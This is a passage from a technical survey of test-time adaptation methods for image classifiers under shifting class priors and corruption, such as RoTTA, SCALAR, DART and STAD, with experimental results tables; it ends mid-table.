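Age can raise the score by at most 0.5. A new image with more than half the maximum entropy therefore cannot replace an image the model was certain about, no matter how old. Because severe corruption tends to raise entropy, images from clear weather may stay in memory long after fog sets in.

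RoTTA limits the influence of old images on training by weighting each image by e^(−A/N) / (1 + e^(−A/N)), where A is the number of images that have arrived since and N is the number of memory slots. The weight is 0.5 for a new image and, with 64 slots, falls below 0.01 after about 300 more have arrived. A species that has been absent for 300 images therefore has almost no influence on the training loss, even if it still fills its quota in memory.

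RoTTA doesn't use these weights to compute its normalization statistics. After each batch of 64 images, the statistics move 5 percent of the way toward those of the whole memory, so they cover half the distance in about 900 images. RoTTA uses these slowly changing statistics for every prediction. It trains only the normalization layers' scales and shifts, with an averaged teacher as in CoTTA.

In the original experiments, RoTTA had an error of 25.2 percent on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 43.5 for the unadapted model and 31.1 for NOTE. On CIFAR-100-C, the error was 35.0 percent for RoTTA, 46.4 for the unadapted model and 73.8 for NOTE. Every part of the method was necessary. On CIFAR-10-C, training on the stream instead of the balanced memory raised RoTTA's error to 47.1 percent, and normalizing with batch statistics raised it to 75.4. Replacing the teacher with plain entropy minimization raised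 it to 78.2 percent, so a balanced memory alone does not prevent failure.

### When priors and inputs both change freely

The streams in those experiments contained runs of one class at a time. Li and colleagues' 2023 setting, practical test-time adaptation, instead allows any class mix, as in their streams described earlier.

According to the GRoTTA paper, a small memory itself causes skew when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, 64 slots can hold at most 64 of them, and the model then learns to favor those. GRoTTA's memory has a nominal capacity of 1,024 images, divided into one queue per predicted class. Each queue drops its oldest image first, regardless of entropy. Each update uses a random batch from the memory, plus the current batch at 1 percent of the weight, and discourages predictions that differ from the source model's.

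The table shows the error in percent, averaged over four degrees of imbalance.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 43.8 | 46.6 | 82.1 |
| LAME | 40.3 | 36.1 | 78.4 |
| NOTE | 30.8 | 80.0 | 98.9 |
| RoTTA | 22.3 | 40.6 | 77.5 |
| GRoTTA | 7.7 | 18.6 | 67.0 |

GRoTTA's lead comes mostly from a final correction of its outputs, similar to LAME's. On CIFAR-100-C, this correction reduced the error from 37.0 to 18.6 percent. Training the network's parameters contributed only about one point.

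The memory helped mainly by improving normalization. From the mildest to the most severe imbalance, error on CIFAR-100-C rose from 37.7 to 60.7 percent with slowly updated statistics from the raw stream, but only from 37.0 to 39.3 percent with statistics from the balanced memory.

### Wrong labels in the memory

All these memories sort images by predicted class, so the model's mistakes affect the balance. In the two-class example, suppose that class A makes up 80 percent of the stream and the memory gives half its slots to each predicted class. On clean inputs, 95 percent of the images the model labels A and 33 percent of those it labels B are actually As. The memory is then 64 percent A, which is closer to balanced than the stream.

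On corrupted inputs, 89 percent of the images the model labels A and 73 percent of those it labels B belong to class A. A memory with equal numbers of each predicted label is therefore 81 percent A, slightly more than the stream. Because the model labels only 45 percent of the inputs A, equal quotas increase the share of the class that was already too common.

Li and colleagues found that memory-based methods can fail under heavy corruption, but their results don't show that wrong labels are the cause. Under the most severe imbalance on ImageNet-C, the unadapted model's error on Gaussian noise was 94.6 percent, while RoTTA's was 98.0 and GRoTTA's 99.0. However, Gaussian noise came twelfth in the sequence, when errors could have accumulated. GRoTTA reduced the error from 92.5 to 78.2 percent on shot noise, which came fourth, and from 96.6 to 66.4 percent under reduced contrast. The contrast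 result shows that adaptation can help even when the unadapted model is nearly always wrong. To isolate the effect of wrong labels, an experimenter could run the same stream twice, sorting the memory by predicted labels in one run and by true labels in the other.

Wrong labels seem to matter less when a method uses them only to estimate its bias toward each class. *Adaptive Debiasing Tsallis Entropy for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) replaced increasing shares of the labels with random wrong ones, and accuracy fell only from 65.9 to 65.4 percent when 80 percent were wrong. But random errors spread over all classes and partly cancel out, whereas a corruption can make a classifier label most boars as deer.

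Several later methods change which images the memory keeps. *DARDA* (2024) stores only images typical of the current corruption. *Resilient Practical Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) does almost the opposite of RoTTA and first removes old images with very confident predictions, because the model may overfit to them. Both still sort images by predicted class. *ADVMEM* (2025) initially fills the memory with artificial images, made by altering random noise until the network confidently assigns it to a chosen class. These images represent classes that have not yet appeared, but they do not reflect the current corruption.

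### Shortening the delay with BP-TTA

A memory also lags behind the stream. *BP-TTA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this lag by filling each class's quota in the training batch with the most confident images from the current batch, and using stored images only to fill gaps. For an image stored *a* batches ago in a memory of *K* slots, its eviction score is e^(*a*/*K*) + *U*, which grows without limit as the image ages. Any stored image is therefore eventually replaced by a new one with the same predicted label, which RoTTA's score does not guarantee.

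One experiment tested the effect of delay by dividing each ImageNet-C corruption into several segments and spreading the segments through the stream. More segments mean more frequent switches between corruptions. The table gives the error in percent.

| Segments per corruption | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoTTA | 68.6 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.6 |
| BP-TTA | 66.8 | 69.3 | 72.2 | 73.2 | 74.9 |

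Frequent switching added 10.0 points to RoTTA's error and 8.1 to BP-TTA's, so using current images removed only about a fifth of the increase.

BP-TTA also keeps a prototype for each class, which is a running average of the features of confidently labeled images. It trains the network to move images closer to their class's prototype. On CIFAR-10-C, prototypes helped only when combined with balanced batches, where they lowered the error from 25.6 to 21.8 percent. Used alone, they raised it from 43.5 to 50.9 percent.

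### Controlling the class mix of the pseudo-labels

Amar and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, store predictions instead of images. The marginal in the title is the average share of each class in the pseudo-labels over a stretch of the stream. Their method, SCALAR, keeps this average close to a chosen target prior π:

1. An averaged teacher scores every class for each image in the batch. The scores join a queue of the latest N = 1,024 predictions, and the oldest leave.
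2. SCALAR converts the queue to probabilities, using a temperature of 0.1 that makes them more extreme. The result is a table with a row for each image and a column for each class.
3. It rescales each row to sum to 1, then each column to sum to Nπ(y). It does this five times and finishes with the rows. This is the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm.
4. The rows for the current batch become the balanced targets, q̃.
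5. The student, which sees altered versions of the images, takes one gradient step on the loss

L = (1 − λ) · L_consistency − λ Σ_y q̃(y) log p(y)

Here p is the student's prediction, L_consistency measures its disagreement with the teacher's original prediction, and λ is 0.5. The teacher then moves toward the student. SCALAR uses only the consistency loss until the queue is full. The prior π is uniform unless an engineer supplies another.

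If the rescaling converges, every balanced target has the form q̃(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · v(y), where the weights v(y) make the average target over the queue match π. This is the same form as the correction for class priors, but SCALAR applies it to the targets the student learns from instead of the predictions the system reports.

Suppose a queue holds ten images, and the teacher gives eight of them a 90 percent probability of being A and the other two a 20 percent probability. If we ignore temperature, a uniform target multiplies the odds of A by 0.177. The probability of A drops to 61 percent for the eight images and to 4 percent for the other two. The eight still push the student toward A, but less strongly.

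A uniform target can also create errors. If eight of the ten images really are As, lowering A's average predicted probability to 50 percent assigns at least 30 percent of the total probability to the wrong class. In general, this minimum share is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true class shares and the target shares.

### Results on skewed streams

Amar and Lindenbaum built their skewed streams from ImageNet-C at severity 5 and used a vision transformer in most experiments. In the fixed-skew stream, each of the 15 corruptions has 50 dominant classes with 100 images each, and the other 950 classes have one image each. The dominant classes make up 84 percent of the images, and they change with each corruption. If each new set is chosen at random, the absolute changes in class shares at each switch add up to about 1.6, out of a possible 2.

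Under this skew, a uniform target would put at least 79 percent of the probability in q̃ on wrong classes, even if the teacher were always right. The combined loss limits the effect of these errors because it puts the other half of its weight on the teacher's original prediction.

The table compares three adaptation speeds, which differ in learning rate and in how fast the teacher follows the student. The true prior is the actual class mix of each corruption's images, which would be unknown in deployment. The first three results are errors on the corrupted stream, in percent, and the last two are errors on clean images afterwards.

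| Speed | No balancing | Uniform target | True prior | Clean, no balancing | Clean, uniform target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 86.8 | 48.1 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 21.1 |
| Medium | 48.3 | 42.9 | 42.5 | 25.2 | 18.2 |
| Slow | 47.5 | 49.1 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 17.3 |

Amar and Lindenbaum count a run as collapsed if its final clean error is above 95 percent. At the fast speed, the method without balancing collapsed in two of three runs, while SCALAR never did. Making the teacher's predictions more extreme without balancing them also led to two collapses, so the improvement came from the balancing.

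Slowing adaptation prevented collapse about as well as balancing did. Slow adaptation without balancing had an error of 47.5 percent, slightly lower than fast adaptation with a uniform target. SCALAR's main benefit was to make medium-speed adaptation usable, with an error 4.6 points below the best result without balancing. At that speed, using the true prior instead of the uniform target reduced the error by only 0.4 points.

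In the dynamic-skew stream, the number of dominant classes and how strongly they dominate also change from one corruption to the next. A dominant class has between 25 and 250 times as many images as a rare one, while the dominant classes' combined share stays roughly constant. Amar and Lindenbaum added SCALAR to EATA and left out EATA's penalty on parameter changes. At a learning rate where EATA was stable, adding SCALAR with a uniform target reduced the error from 50.8 to 49.6 percent, a difference well within the variation between runs. At 60 times that rate, EATA collapsed in four of eight runs and averaged 77.0 percent error, while the combination never collapsed and averaged 57.0 percent. They did not report a result with the true prior for this stream.

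Class priors and corruption change at the same moments in both streams, so the experiments can't separate their effects. Two longer streams keep the priors constant. Each repeats the 15 corruptions five times with the same 50 favored classes. The remaining 950 classes appear occasionally in one of these streams and never in the other. The table shows the error, in percent, in the first and fifth passes.

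| Stream | EATA alone | Uniform target | True prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dominant classes, 950 rare | 58.1 → 78.6 | 49.3 → 48.7 | 47.9 → 43.3 |
| Only 50 classes, slower adaptation | 51.2 → 44.2 | 51.6 → 48.7 | 51.8 → 42.6 |
| Only 50 classes, faster adaptation | 70.7 → 76.9 | 50.0 → 52.9 | 54.6 → 37.3 |

On the 50-class stream, a uniform target reserves 95 percent of the probability in q̃ for classes that never occur. With slower adaptation, EATA alone gradually specialized in the 50 classes, and adding the uniform target made it 4.5 points worse. With faster adaptation, EATA alone collapsed in one of two runs. The uniform target prevented the collapse but also any improvement, while using the true prior as the target gave the lowest error in the table. An engineer who knew which 50 classes could occur might also exclude the other 950 from the predictions, and the experiment does not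 show how much SCALAR would add to that.

### When to push predictions toward uniform

A uniform target helps when adaptation narrows the range of predicted classes faster than the stream does. The target is wrong, but its error is limited, while the bias from training on the model's own predictions can grow until the model fails. When adaptation is already stable, there is no such bias to prevent, so the target only adds error. This explains why the same target gained 38.7 points at the fast speed and lost 1.6 at the slow one.

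The pattern is the same on balanced streams, where the target is correct. SCALAR reduced the teacher–student method's error on ordinary ImageNet-C from 38.1 to 36.1 percent. With Tent on a ResNet-50, it reduced the error from 67.5 to 66.5 percent at the best learning rate, and from 88.3 to 67.4 percent at 320 times that rate. Few engineers would deliberately choose such a high rate. The fast setting in the skewed experiment is more worrying because it used the same learning rate as the balanced stream, although parts of the teacher changed faster.

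Corruption can make an estimated prior worse than a uniform one. In the corrupted two-class stream, A's true share is 80 percent, so a uniform target of 50 percent would be closer than BBSE's estimate of 36 percent. It is safer to use knowledge of which classes cannot occur. For example, an ecologist can set the target to zero for species that do not live near the camera, without estimating the shares of the rest.

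### Choosing between a memory and marginal control

The storage figures below are for 1,000 classes and color images of 224 × 224 pixels, with one byte per color value.

| Method | Contents | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| NOTE, RoTTA | 64 images | 10 MB |
| BP-TTA | 1,000 images | 150 MB |
| GRoTTA | up to 2,000 images | 300 MB |
| SCALAR | 1,024 sets of class scores | 4 MB |

SCALAR added no measurable running time. It also doesn't store images, which matters where privacy rules forbid it. But its queue should probably be at least as long as the number of classes. On balanced ImageNet-C, the error with a queue of 512 was 38.2 percent, no better than without SCALAR.

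How quickly a memory replaces old images depends on how common each class is. On ImageNet-C, GRoTTA stores two images per class. If its predictions were correct on the fixed-skew stream, it would replace both images of a dominant class within about 120 incoming images, but a rare class would take about 11,900, which is the length of two full corruptions. At ten images an hour, that is 50 days. SCALAR always trains on current images, and only its class weights depend on the past 1,024 predictions, which cover about four days at the same rate.

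Neither approach needs to know the priors, but both aim for equal class proportions by default. When some classes are absent, a uniform marginal target still pushes predictions toward every class, while a memory balances only the classes that seem to be present, because it has no images of a class that the model never predicts. For a camera that records only 12 of a model's 200 species, a memory is the safer choice unless someone can supply the list of 12.

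How well a balancing method works depends on the network as much as on the stream. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, a balanced memory helped mostly by supplying better batch-normalization statistics. Amar and Lindenbaum did not compare SCALAR with NOTE or RoTTA, and their experiments on skewed streams used a transformer without batch normalization, which could not benefit from a balanced memory in this way. SCALAR changes only the training targets, so in a batch-normalized network it would not correct statistics distorted by a long run of deer images.

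## Combining input adaptation with prior correction

A prior correction depends on the model's error rates, and input corruption changes those rates. Several methods therefore adapt the network to the corrupted inputs, estimate the class priors from the adapted network, and adjust its predictions to match those priors. They differ most in where the prior estimate comes from.

### What generalized label shift assumes

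Two of these methods rely on generalized label shift. Under this assumption, the priors and the inputs may both change, provided that some function h of the inputs keeps the same distribution within each class:

p_t(h(x)|y) = p_s(h(x)|y)

*Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation* (Wu, Datta et al., 2024) gives the example of brain scans from clinics whose machines differ in brightness and resolution. A network that extracted only the anatomy would produce the same features regardless of the machine. A classifier using those features would have fixed error rates within each class, so BBSE would work again.

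The equation also holds if h maps every image to the same number, so the assumption helps only if h preserves the information that separates the classes. This isn't always possible. In the one-feature example, h would have to subtract 1 from corrupted inputs and leave clean ones alone, but an input's value isn't enough to tell whether it is corrupted. A second measurement, such as the haziness of the whole picture, could make it possible to tell. If noise has erased fine detail, h can make clean and noisy images match only by ignoring that detail in the clean ones too. Unlabeled inputs can also fit several explanations, so a network can align the overall distribution of features while mixing up the classes.

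### Priors from the current predictions: ODS and ROID

*ODS* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2023) starts from the source model's probabilities and refines them much as LAME does, by encouraging similar images to share a label. It measures similarity with the adapted network's features, which corruption should distort less than the source model's. It keeps the latest refined labels in a queue and uses each class's share of the queue as the estimated prior. ODS then uses this estimate to give common classes less weight in training. Its final prediction for each class is proportional to √(z · f), where z is the refined probability of the class and f is the adapted network's probability.

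The tests of ODS used CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, with one or several classes ten times as common as the others. The unadapted model was 55.8 percent accurate. NOTE, the method with a balanced memory, reached 77.2 percent alone and 80.7 percent with ODS. ODS also raised Tent's accuracy from 56.2 to 66.0 percent and CoTTA's from 60.6 to 74.7 percent. With NOTE, reweighting the training loss alone barely improved accuracy, so the improvement came from correcting the predictions.

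The paper's error bound has one term for the error in the estimated priors and another for the largest change in any confusion rate. The second term has a factor of 2(K − 1) for K classes. With ten classes, a change of six percentage points pushes the bound above 1, so the bound guarantees little unless the features are almost perfectly restored.

Marsden, Döbler and Yang, in *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*, use a simpler estimate in their method, ROID. They average the adapted network's predicted probabilities over the current batch to get p̂, then smooth it:

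p̄ = (p̂ + γ) / (1 + γK), with γ = max(1/B, 1/K) / max_c p̂_c

Here B is the batch size. ROID multiplies each prediction by p̄ and rescales the result, which leaves predictions for a balanced batch unchanged. Suppose a batch of 64 images appears to be 90 percent deer, with nine other species sharing the rest equally. In the raw estimate, deer are 81 times as common as each other species, but smoothing reduces the ratio to about 8.

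The correction changes only the output, so it cannot bias later training. During training, ROID also gives more weight to confident predictions that differ from the recent average, which should keep the network's own prior close to uniform. After each update, ROID moves the trained weights 1 percent of the way back to their source values.

On streams sorted by class, the unadapted model's error averaged 54.6 percent. Adapting it with ROID's training loss alone raised the error to 80.0 percent. Adding input weighting lowered this to 60.4 percent, and then averaging the adapted weights with the source weights lowered it to 46.7 percent. Adding a loss that encourages consistent predictions on altered images brought the error to 45.7 percent, and adding prior correction brought it to 26.8 percent. On shuffled streams, prior correction left the error unchanged at 43.9 percent.

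### The label shift adapter

A model trained on imbalanced classes carries that imbalance into its predictions, and entropy minimization then reinforces it. *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by training a small network before deployment to adjust the source model for a given class prior.

The adapter changes only the end of the source model. If h is the feature vector that enters the final layer, with weights W and offsets b, the adjusted class scores are

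z = (γ_h h + β_h)(W + ΔW) + (b + Δb)

The adapter outputs γ_h, β_h, ΔW and Δb. Its training works as follows:

1. Freeze the source model and pick one of three priors: the training mix π_s, a uniform mix, or the training mix in reverse order.
2. Feed the chosen prior to the adapter, and compute the adjusted scores for a batch of labeled training images.
3. Add τ log π_s(y) to each class's score, with τ = 0, 1 or 2 for the three priors in that order.
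4. Update the adapter to reduce the cross-entropy between the resulting probabilities and the true labels.

On the training data, the total score, including the added term τ log π_s(y), should approach log p(x|y) + log π_s(y), so the adapter's own score must approach log p(x|y) + (1 − τ) log π_s(y). This is the right score for the training mix when τ = 0, for equal classes when τ = 1, and for priors proportional to 1/π_s when τ = 2. Those last priors are the training mix reversed if class sizes fall by a constant factor from one class to the next. The adapter thus learns the usual prior correction at these three values of τ and has to interpolate between them.

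After deployment, the system keeps a running average of the adjusted predictions, starting from equal class shares, and feeds it to the adapter as the estimated prior. At the same time, it trains the normalization layers by entropy minimization. Correcting predictions for the current prior and averaging them to get the next one is an online form of expectation-maximization, so it has that method's weakness when corruption distorts the probabilities.

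Park and colleagues trained on a version of CIFAR-10 whose most common class had 100 times as many images as its rarest, and tested on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 with seven fixed class mixes. The table shows accuracy in percent. Ratios compare the most common class with the rarest.

| Method | Like training, 50:1 | Equal classes | Reversed, 50:1 | Average of seven mixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 56.8 | 44.7 | 33.9 | 45.1 |
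| Re-estimated normalization | 78.6 | 53.2 | 25.2 | 52.7 |
| Tent | 80.4 | 43.7 | 20.3 | 49.2 |
| Tent with adapter | 80.4 | 53.9 | 30.3 | 55.2 |
| NOTE's normalization | 76.2 | 62.2 | 49.7 | 62.8 |
| NOTE's normalization with adapter | 80.6 | 63.3 | 71.6 | 72.6 |

With Tent, the adapter raised accuracy on the reversed mix by ten points, but accuracy was still lower than the unadapted model's. With NOTE's normalization layers, which depend less on the batch, the adapter raised accuracy by 22 points. One likely reason for the difference is that ordinary batch normalization makes the predicted class mix more even than the true mix, so the adapter receives a poor estimate.

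Adding a direct score adjustment based on an estimated prior to NOTE's normalization gave only 39.7 percent accuracy on the reversed mix. The adapter's estimates of the prior were good enough on most streams, and supplying the true prior raised average accuracy only from 72.6 to 73.9 percent. The largest gain was on the balanced stream, from 63.3 to 69.6 percent.

Models trained on computer-generated images were tested on real photographs from VisDA-C, with the class imbalance reversed between training and testing. The unadapted model scored 51.5 percent, Tent 48.7, and Tent with the adapter 73.0.

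The adapter receives a single number instead of the full prior, because this made training more stable. The number is a weighted sum of the class shares, with weights that follow the order of class sizes in training. If three classes have weights 1, 2 and 3, then equal shares, a stream containing only the second class, and an even split between the first and third all give the value 2, so the adapter treats them alike. It also learns nothing from a balanced training set, because all three training priors are then the same. It therefore suits deployments in which rare classes become common or common classes become even more common, but not those in which the mix changes arbitrarily.

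### DART and recurring class confusions

After re-centering in the one-feature example, the remaining error depends only on the class mix. When 90 percent of inputs are class A, moving the boundary by 1.9 would raise accuracy from 62 to 93 percent, whatever constant the corruption adds. A system could therefore learn this correction on clean data and apply it to corrupted data.

Jang and Chung (2024), in *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation*, found a similar pattern in real networks. After normalization was re-estimated, CIFAR-10 classifiers mislabeled many images of the most common classes, usually confusing them with similar classes: airplanes with ships, cars with trucks and cats with dogs. For a given class mix, the confusions were much the same on clean, noisy, blurred and snowy images.

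Their method, DART, trains a small network to undo these confusions:

1. Draw batches of clean, labeled training images with widely varying class mixes from a Dirichlet distribution.
2. Run the source model with normalization statistics from each batch, and average its predicted probabilities.
3. Measure the average confidence of the predictions by their cross-entropy from a uniform distribution.
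4. Feed the average prediction and the confidence to the small network, which outputs a K × K matrix W and a vector b.
5. Replace each image's class scores f(x) with f(x)W + b, and train the small network to predict the true labels.
6. On balanced batches, penalize any W that differs from the identity matrix and any b that differs from zero.

The source model's weights stay fixed, and DART needs only one round of training for all corruptions. After deployment, it computes the two inputs from the original source model with re-estimated normalization, even if another method is updating a second copy of the model. It then corrects the updated copy's scores, and the corrected scores can provide better pseudo-labels.

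The confidence measure is necessary because normalization can hide a skewed class mix. In the one-feature example, re-centering also leaves most inputs close to the boundary, so low confidence reveals the problem. Jang and Chung observed the same effect on noisy CIFAR-10 images. As one class came to dominate, the average prediction first moved away from uniform and then back toward it, while accuracy kept falling. Without the confidence measure, DART's accuracy on balanced streams fell from 85.2 to 81.8 percent.

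The table shows accuracy, in percent, on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 for a source model trained on balanced classes.

| Method | Equal classes | 10:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 71.7 | 71.3 | 71.4 |
| Re-estimated normalization | 85.2 | 79.0 | 67.0 |
| With DART, vector only | 85.4 | 83.6 | 80.7 |
| With DART, matrix and vector | 85.2 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| Tent with DART | 86.5 | 86.7 | 88.2 |
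| NOTE | 81.8 | 81.1 | 79.8 |
| ODS | 85.9 | 83.8 | 76.5 |
| ODS with DART | 85.9 | 85.0 | 84.9 |

DART's vector adds a fixed amount to each class's score, which is the same kind of correction as reweighting by class priors. The vector alone accounts for about three quarters of DART's gain at 100:1, and the matrix adds the rest by treating pairs of similar classes differently.

With many classes, one network struggles to both recognize how severe a shift is and correct it. The DART-split variant therefore uses a separate network to decide whether a batch needs correction. Jang and Chung tested it on streams in which a different class dominated each segment. On CIFAR-100-C, with the dominant class making up 83 percent of the inputs, accuracy was 18.8 percent with re-estimated normalization, 41.4 percent with the unadapted model and 50.2 percent with DART-split. On ImageNet-C at the same dominance,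 DART-split again improved on re-estimated normalization (11.5 percent against 8.4) but was less accurate than the unadapted model (18.0 percent).

Jang and Chung also tried two features of the label shift adapter inside DART. Changing the final layer's parameters instead of transforming the class scores lowered accuracy at 100:1 from 85.1 to 82.3 percent. Training on only three kinds of class mix raised it to 87.3 percent because the test used one of those kinds, but accuracy was much lower on streams where the dominant class kept changing. Neither experiment tested the full adapter on the imbalanced training sets for which it was built.

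### Retraining features between prior estimates

ROID and DART correct each batch using the current predictions. The online feature updates that Wu, Datta and colleagues proposed instead improve the network periodically and pass it to an existing label-shift method:

1. At each step, estimate the priors and update the correction with a method such as FTH, ATLAS or online regression, using the latest network.
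2. Every 100 steps, train the feature layers on the unlabeled inputs collected since the last update. The training task is self-supervised, meaning that its answers come from the inputs themselves. For example, software rotates each image and the network must identify the angle.
3. For methods that reweight predictions, train a new final layer on stored source data and recalibrate its probabilities. Use the resulting network in step 1.

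The new final layer is needed because the prior correction starts from the class probabilities in the source distribution, which the old layer may not supply once the features change. The system also needs to estimate each batch's priors before the network trains on that batch. Otherwise, the estimate and the network are no longer independent, and the usual regret proofs fail. With online regression, training first raised the error from 7.5 to 8.3 percent.

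For online regression, the average loss is at most the loss the updated network would have with the true priors, plus a term of order V_T^(1/3) · T^(−1/3) and a smaller term. Better features therefore reduce the loss under the true priors without affecting the rate at which the added terms shrink. This guarantee covers only label shift. Under generalized label shift, it would hold only if the retrained features provided a suitable h.

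On clean CIFAR-10 images under the sine schedule, with 1,000 steps of ten images, feature updates reduced error from 12.0 to 7.5 percent for online regression, from 12.0 to 8.0 percent for FTH and from 12.2 to 10.1 percent for ATLAS. Since these images were uncorrupted, part of the benefit comes from the network learning from more images. Wu and colleagues also report gains for all six label-shift methods they tested under Gaussian noise, fog and pixelation. Each of those streams kept one type of corruption throughout, so these results don't show whether the features can adapt to a corruption that drifts.

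Updating the features after every step increased online regression's running time from about four minutes to 285. It also raised the error to 11.2 percent, because ten images are too few for self-supervised training. Waiting 500 steps raised the error too, to 11.7 percent. At ten images an hour, the recommended 100 steps of ten images take about four days, during which fog could arrive and clear without affecting the features.

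Without stored data for retraining the final layer, the method had an error of 10.4 percent, still below the 12.0 percent without feature updates. Its full gain requires keeping source data, which some deployments cannot do.

### Tracking class prototypes with STAD

Repeated small changes in appearance can also gradually shift each class's features. *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick, 2024) introduces STAD, a method that tracks this movement. STAD keeps the feature layers fixed and represents each class by a prototype, a typical feature vector that also serves as that class's weights in the final layer.

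STAD is a Bayesian filter. It starts each step with a prediction of where the prototypes should be, then corrects the prediction using the new inputs:

1. Assume that each prototype has moved a random distance from its previous position, so its location is now less certain.
2. Estimate the probability that each new feature vector belongs to each class, given its distance from the prototypes and the current class shares.
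3. Move each prototype toward the features assigned to it, by an amount that depends on how many there are and how uncertain the prototype was.
4. Re-estimate the class shares and noise levels from a sliding window of recent steps.
5. Classify the batch with the new prototypes as the final layer's weights.

In one dimension, suppose each prototype's position has a variance of 0.1 after step 1, and images of each class vary around their prototype with a variance of 1. A batch with 30 deer and one boar then moves the deer prototype 75 percent of the way to the average of the deer images, and the boar prototype 9 percent of the way to the boar image. An absent species keeps its prototype, but the uncertainty about the prototype's position grows, so the first images after a long absence move it further.

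One version of STAD uses Gaussian distributions, which makes it a mixture of Kalman filters but requires large matrices. Another version needs less computation. It scales every feature vector to length one and uses the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the Gaussian on a sphere.

STAD estimates the class priors in steps 2 and 4, but its published prediction rule in step 5 assumes equal class shares. The priors can still affect the result indirectly, because the prototypes of common classes move toward the current inputs while those of absent classes do not.

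Schirmer and colleagues tested STAD on three image datasets whose content changes naturally over time. Yearbook contains portraits of American high-school students, and the task is to predict their recorded gender. The training portraits end in 1969 and the test portraits run from 1970 to 2013. EVIS contains pictures of ten kinds of electronics and vehicles, with training images from 2009 to 2011 and test images up to 2020. FMoW-Time contains satellite images of 62 types of land use, with training images from 2002 to 2012 and test images up to 2017. The table gives accuracy in percent for shuffled images and for images sorted by class. The STAD results are for its von Mises–Fisher version.

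| Method | Yearbook, shuffled | Yearbook, sorted | EVIS, shuffled | EVIS, sorted | FMoW-Time, shuffled | FMoW-Time, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 81.3 | 81.3 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 68.9 | 68.9 |
| Re-estimated normalization | 84.5 | 70.5 | 45.7 | 14.5 | 67.6 | 10.1 |
| CoTTA | 84.4 | 66.1 | 46.1 | 14.7 | 68.5 | 10.2 |
| LAME | 81.6 | 82.7 | 56.7 | 69.4 | 68.3 | 83.1 |
| STAD | 85.5 | 84.5 | 56.7 | 62.1 | 68.9 | 86.3 |

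Adapting to the natural drift alone helped only on Yearbook, even though Schirmer and colleagues had searched for the best settings of each competing method. On shuffled EVIS and FMoW-Time, STAD only matched the unadapted model. The large gains came when they sorted the images by class. That order was artificial, so the experiment combines real changes in appearance with simulated runs of one class.

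Without tracking over time, which links each step's prototypes to the next step's, accuracy fell from 85.5 to 61.0 percent on Yearbook and from 86.3 to 68.9 percent on sorted FMoW-Time.

STAD was much weaker on corruption. On CIFAR-10-C, with severity rising gradually from 1 to 5, it averaged 77.0 percent accuracy, compared with 73.5 for the unadapted model, 85.4 for re-estimated normalization and 88.2 for CoTTA. Adjusting the final layer's weights cannot restore information that earlier layers have lost, so STAD is better suited to changes in what the classes look like than to corruption such as that from a deteriorating camera.

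### How quickly each prior estimate reacts

These methods draw on different amounts of past data, which affects how well they can follow a changing class mix.

| Method | Source of the prior estimate | Memory | Labeled source data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODS | Source predictions, refined by similarity | Queue of 20 labels per class | Not needed |
| ROID | Adapted model's average prediction | Current batch | Not needed |
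| Label shift adapter | Adjusted model's average prediction | Running average | Before deployment |
| DART | Average prediction and confidence | Current batch | Before deployment |
| Online feature updates | BBSE with the latest network | Set by the label-shift method | Throughout |
| STAD | Shares of inputs assigned to prototypes | Sliding window | Not needed |

ODS's queue holds 200 labels for ten classes and 20,000 for 1,000 classes. At ten pictures an hour, the larger queue would take 83 days to fill, which is too slow to track a passing herd or even a seasonal change. ROID and DART react within one batch, but their estimates are noisier. If a class makes up 20 percent of the stream, its estimated share from a batch of 64 independent images has a standard error of five percentage points, even if every prediction is right.

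### Pretrained vision-language models

CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with those of a text description of each class, so it can recognize classes without training on labeled examples of them. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, a controlled study from June 2026, tested more than 20 adaptation methods in a common codebase. Its experiments on temporal label correlation used streams with increasingly long runs of the same class. In the most extreme stream, the images arrived one class at a time.

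Most methods performed close to the unadapted model and became slightly worse as the correlation increased. They avoided the severe collapse common in older networks but did not benefit from neighboring images often sharing a label. Two methods designed for skewed batches, StatA and MOON, did benefit, reaching 53.5 and 71.0 percent accuracy respectively in the most extreme stream. Two of MOON's creators also worked on this study, so an independent comparison would be useful.

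StatA and MOON classify all the images in a batch together. They model each class as a cloud of features, with the text description as its initial center, or anchor. The new center is a compromise between the anchor and the average features of the images assigned to the class. The images' share of the weight is

β_k = n_k / (n_k + α_k)

where n_k is the expected number of images in class k. A class with no images stays at its anchor. StatA uses the same α for every class. MOON, which Huang and colleagues introduced, sets α_k = 1/λ_k, where λ_k is the geometric mean of the class's average and highest predicted probabilities in the batch. It also gives uncertain images less weight.

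Suppose half of a batch of 64 images are deer, and the model gives deer an average probability of 0.5 and a highest probability of 0.98. If we ignore the weights for uncertain images, α is 1.4 and the deer center moves 96 percent of the way to the images. A species absent from the batch might have an average probability of 0.0005 and a highest probability of 0.02. MOON would then move that species' center 0.01 percent of the way, whereas a fixed α of 1 would move it 3 percent.

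The skewed class mix affects the predictions through similarity between images. As in LAME, an image's score for a class rises with its total similarity to the images already assigned to that class. If every pair of images had a similarity of 0.2, a class with 20 images would gain a factor of e⁴, or about 55, over a class with none. Neither method needs a separate estimate of the prior to produce this effect.

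Huang and colleagues measured the benefit on 11 datasets with batches of 64 images. The table shows average accuracy in percent. TransCLIP also classifies a batch jointly but has no anchors.

| Classes present in a batch | Unadapted CLIP | TransCLIP | StatA | MOON |
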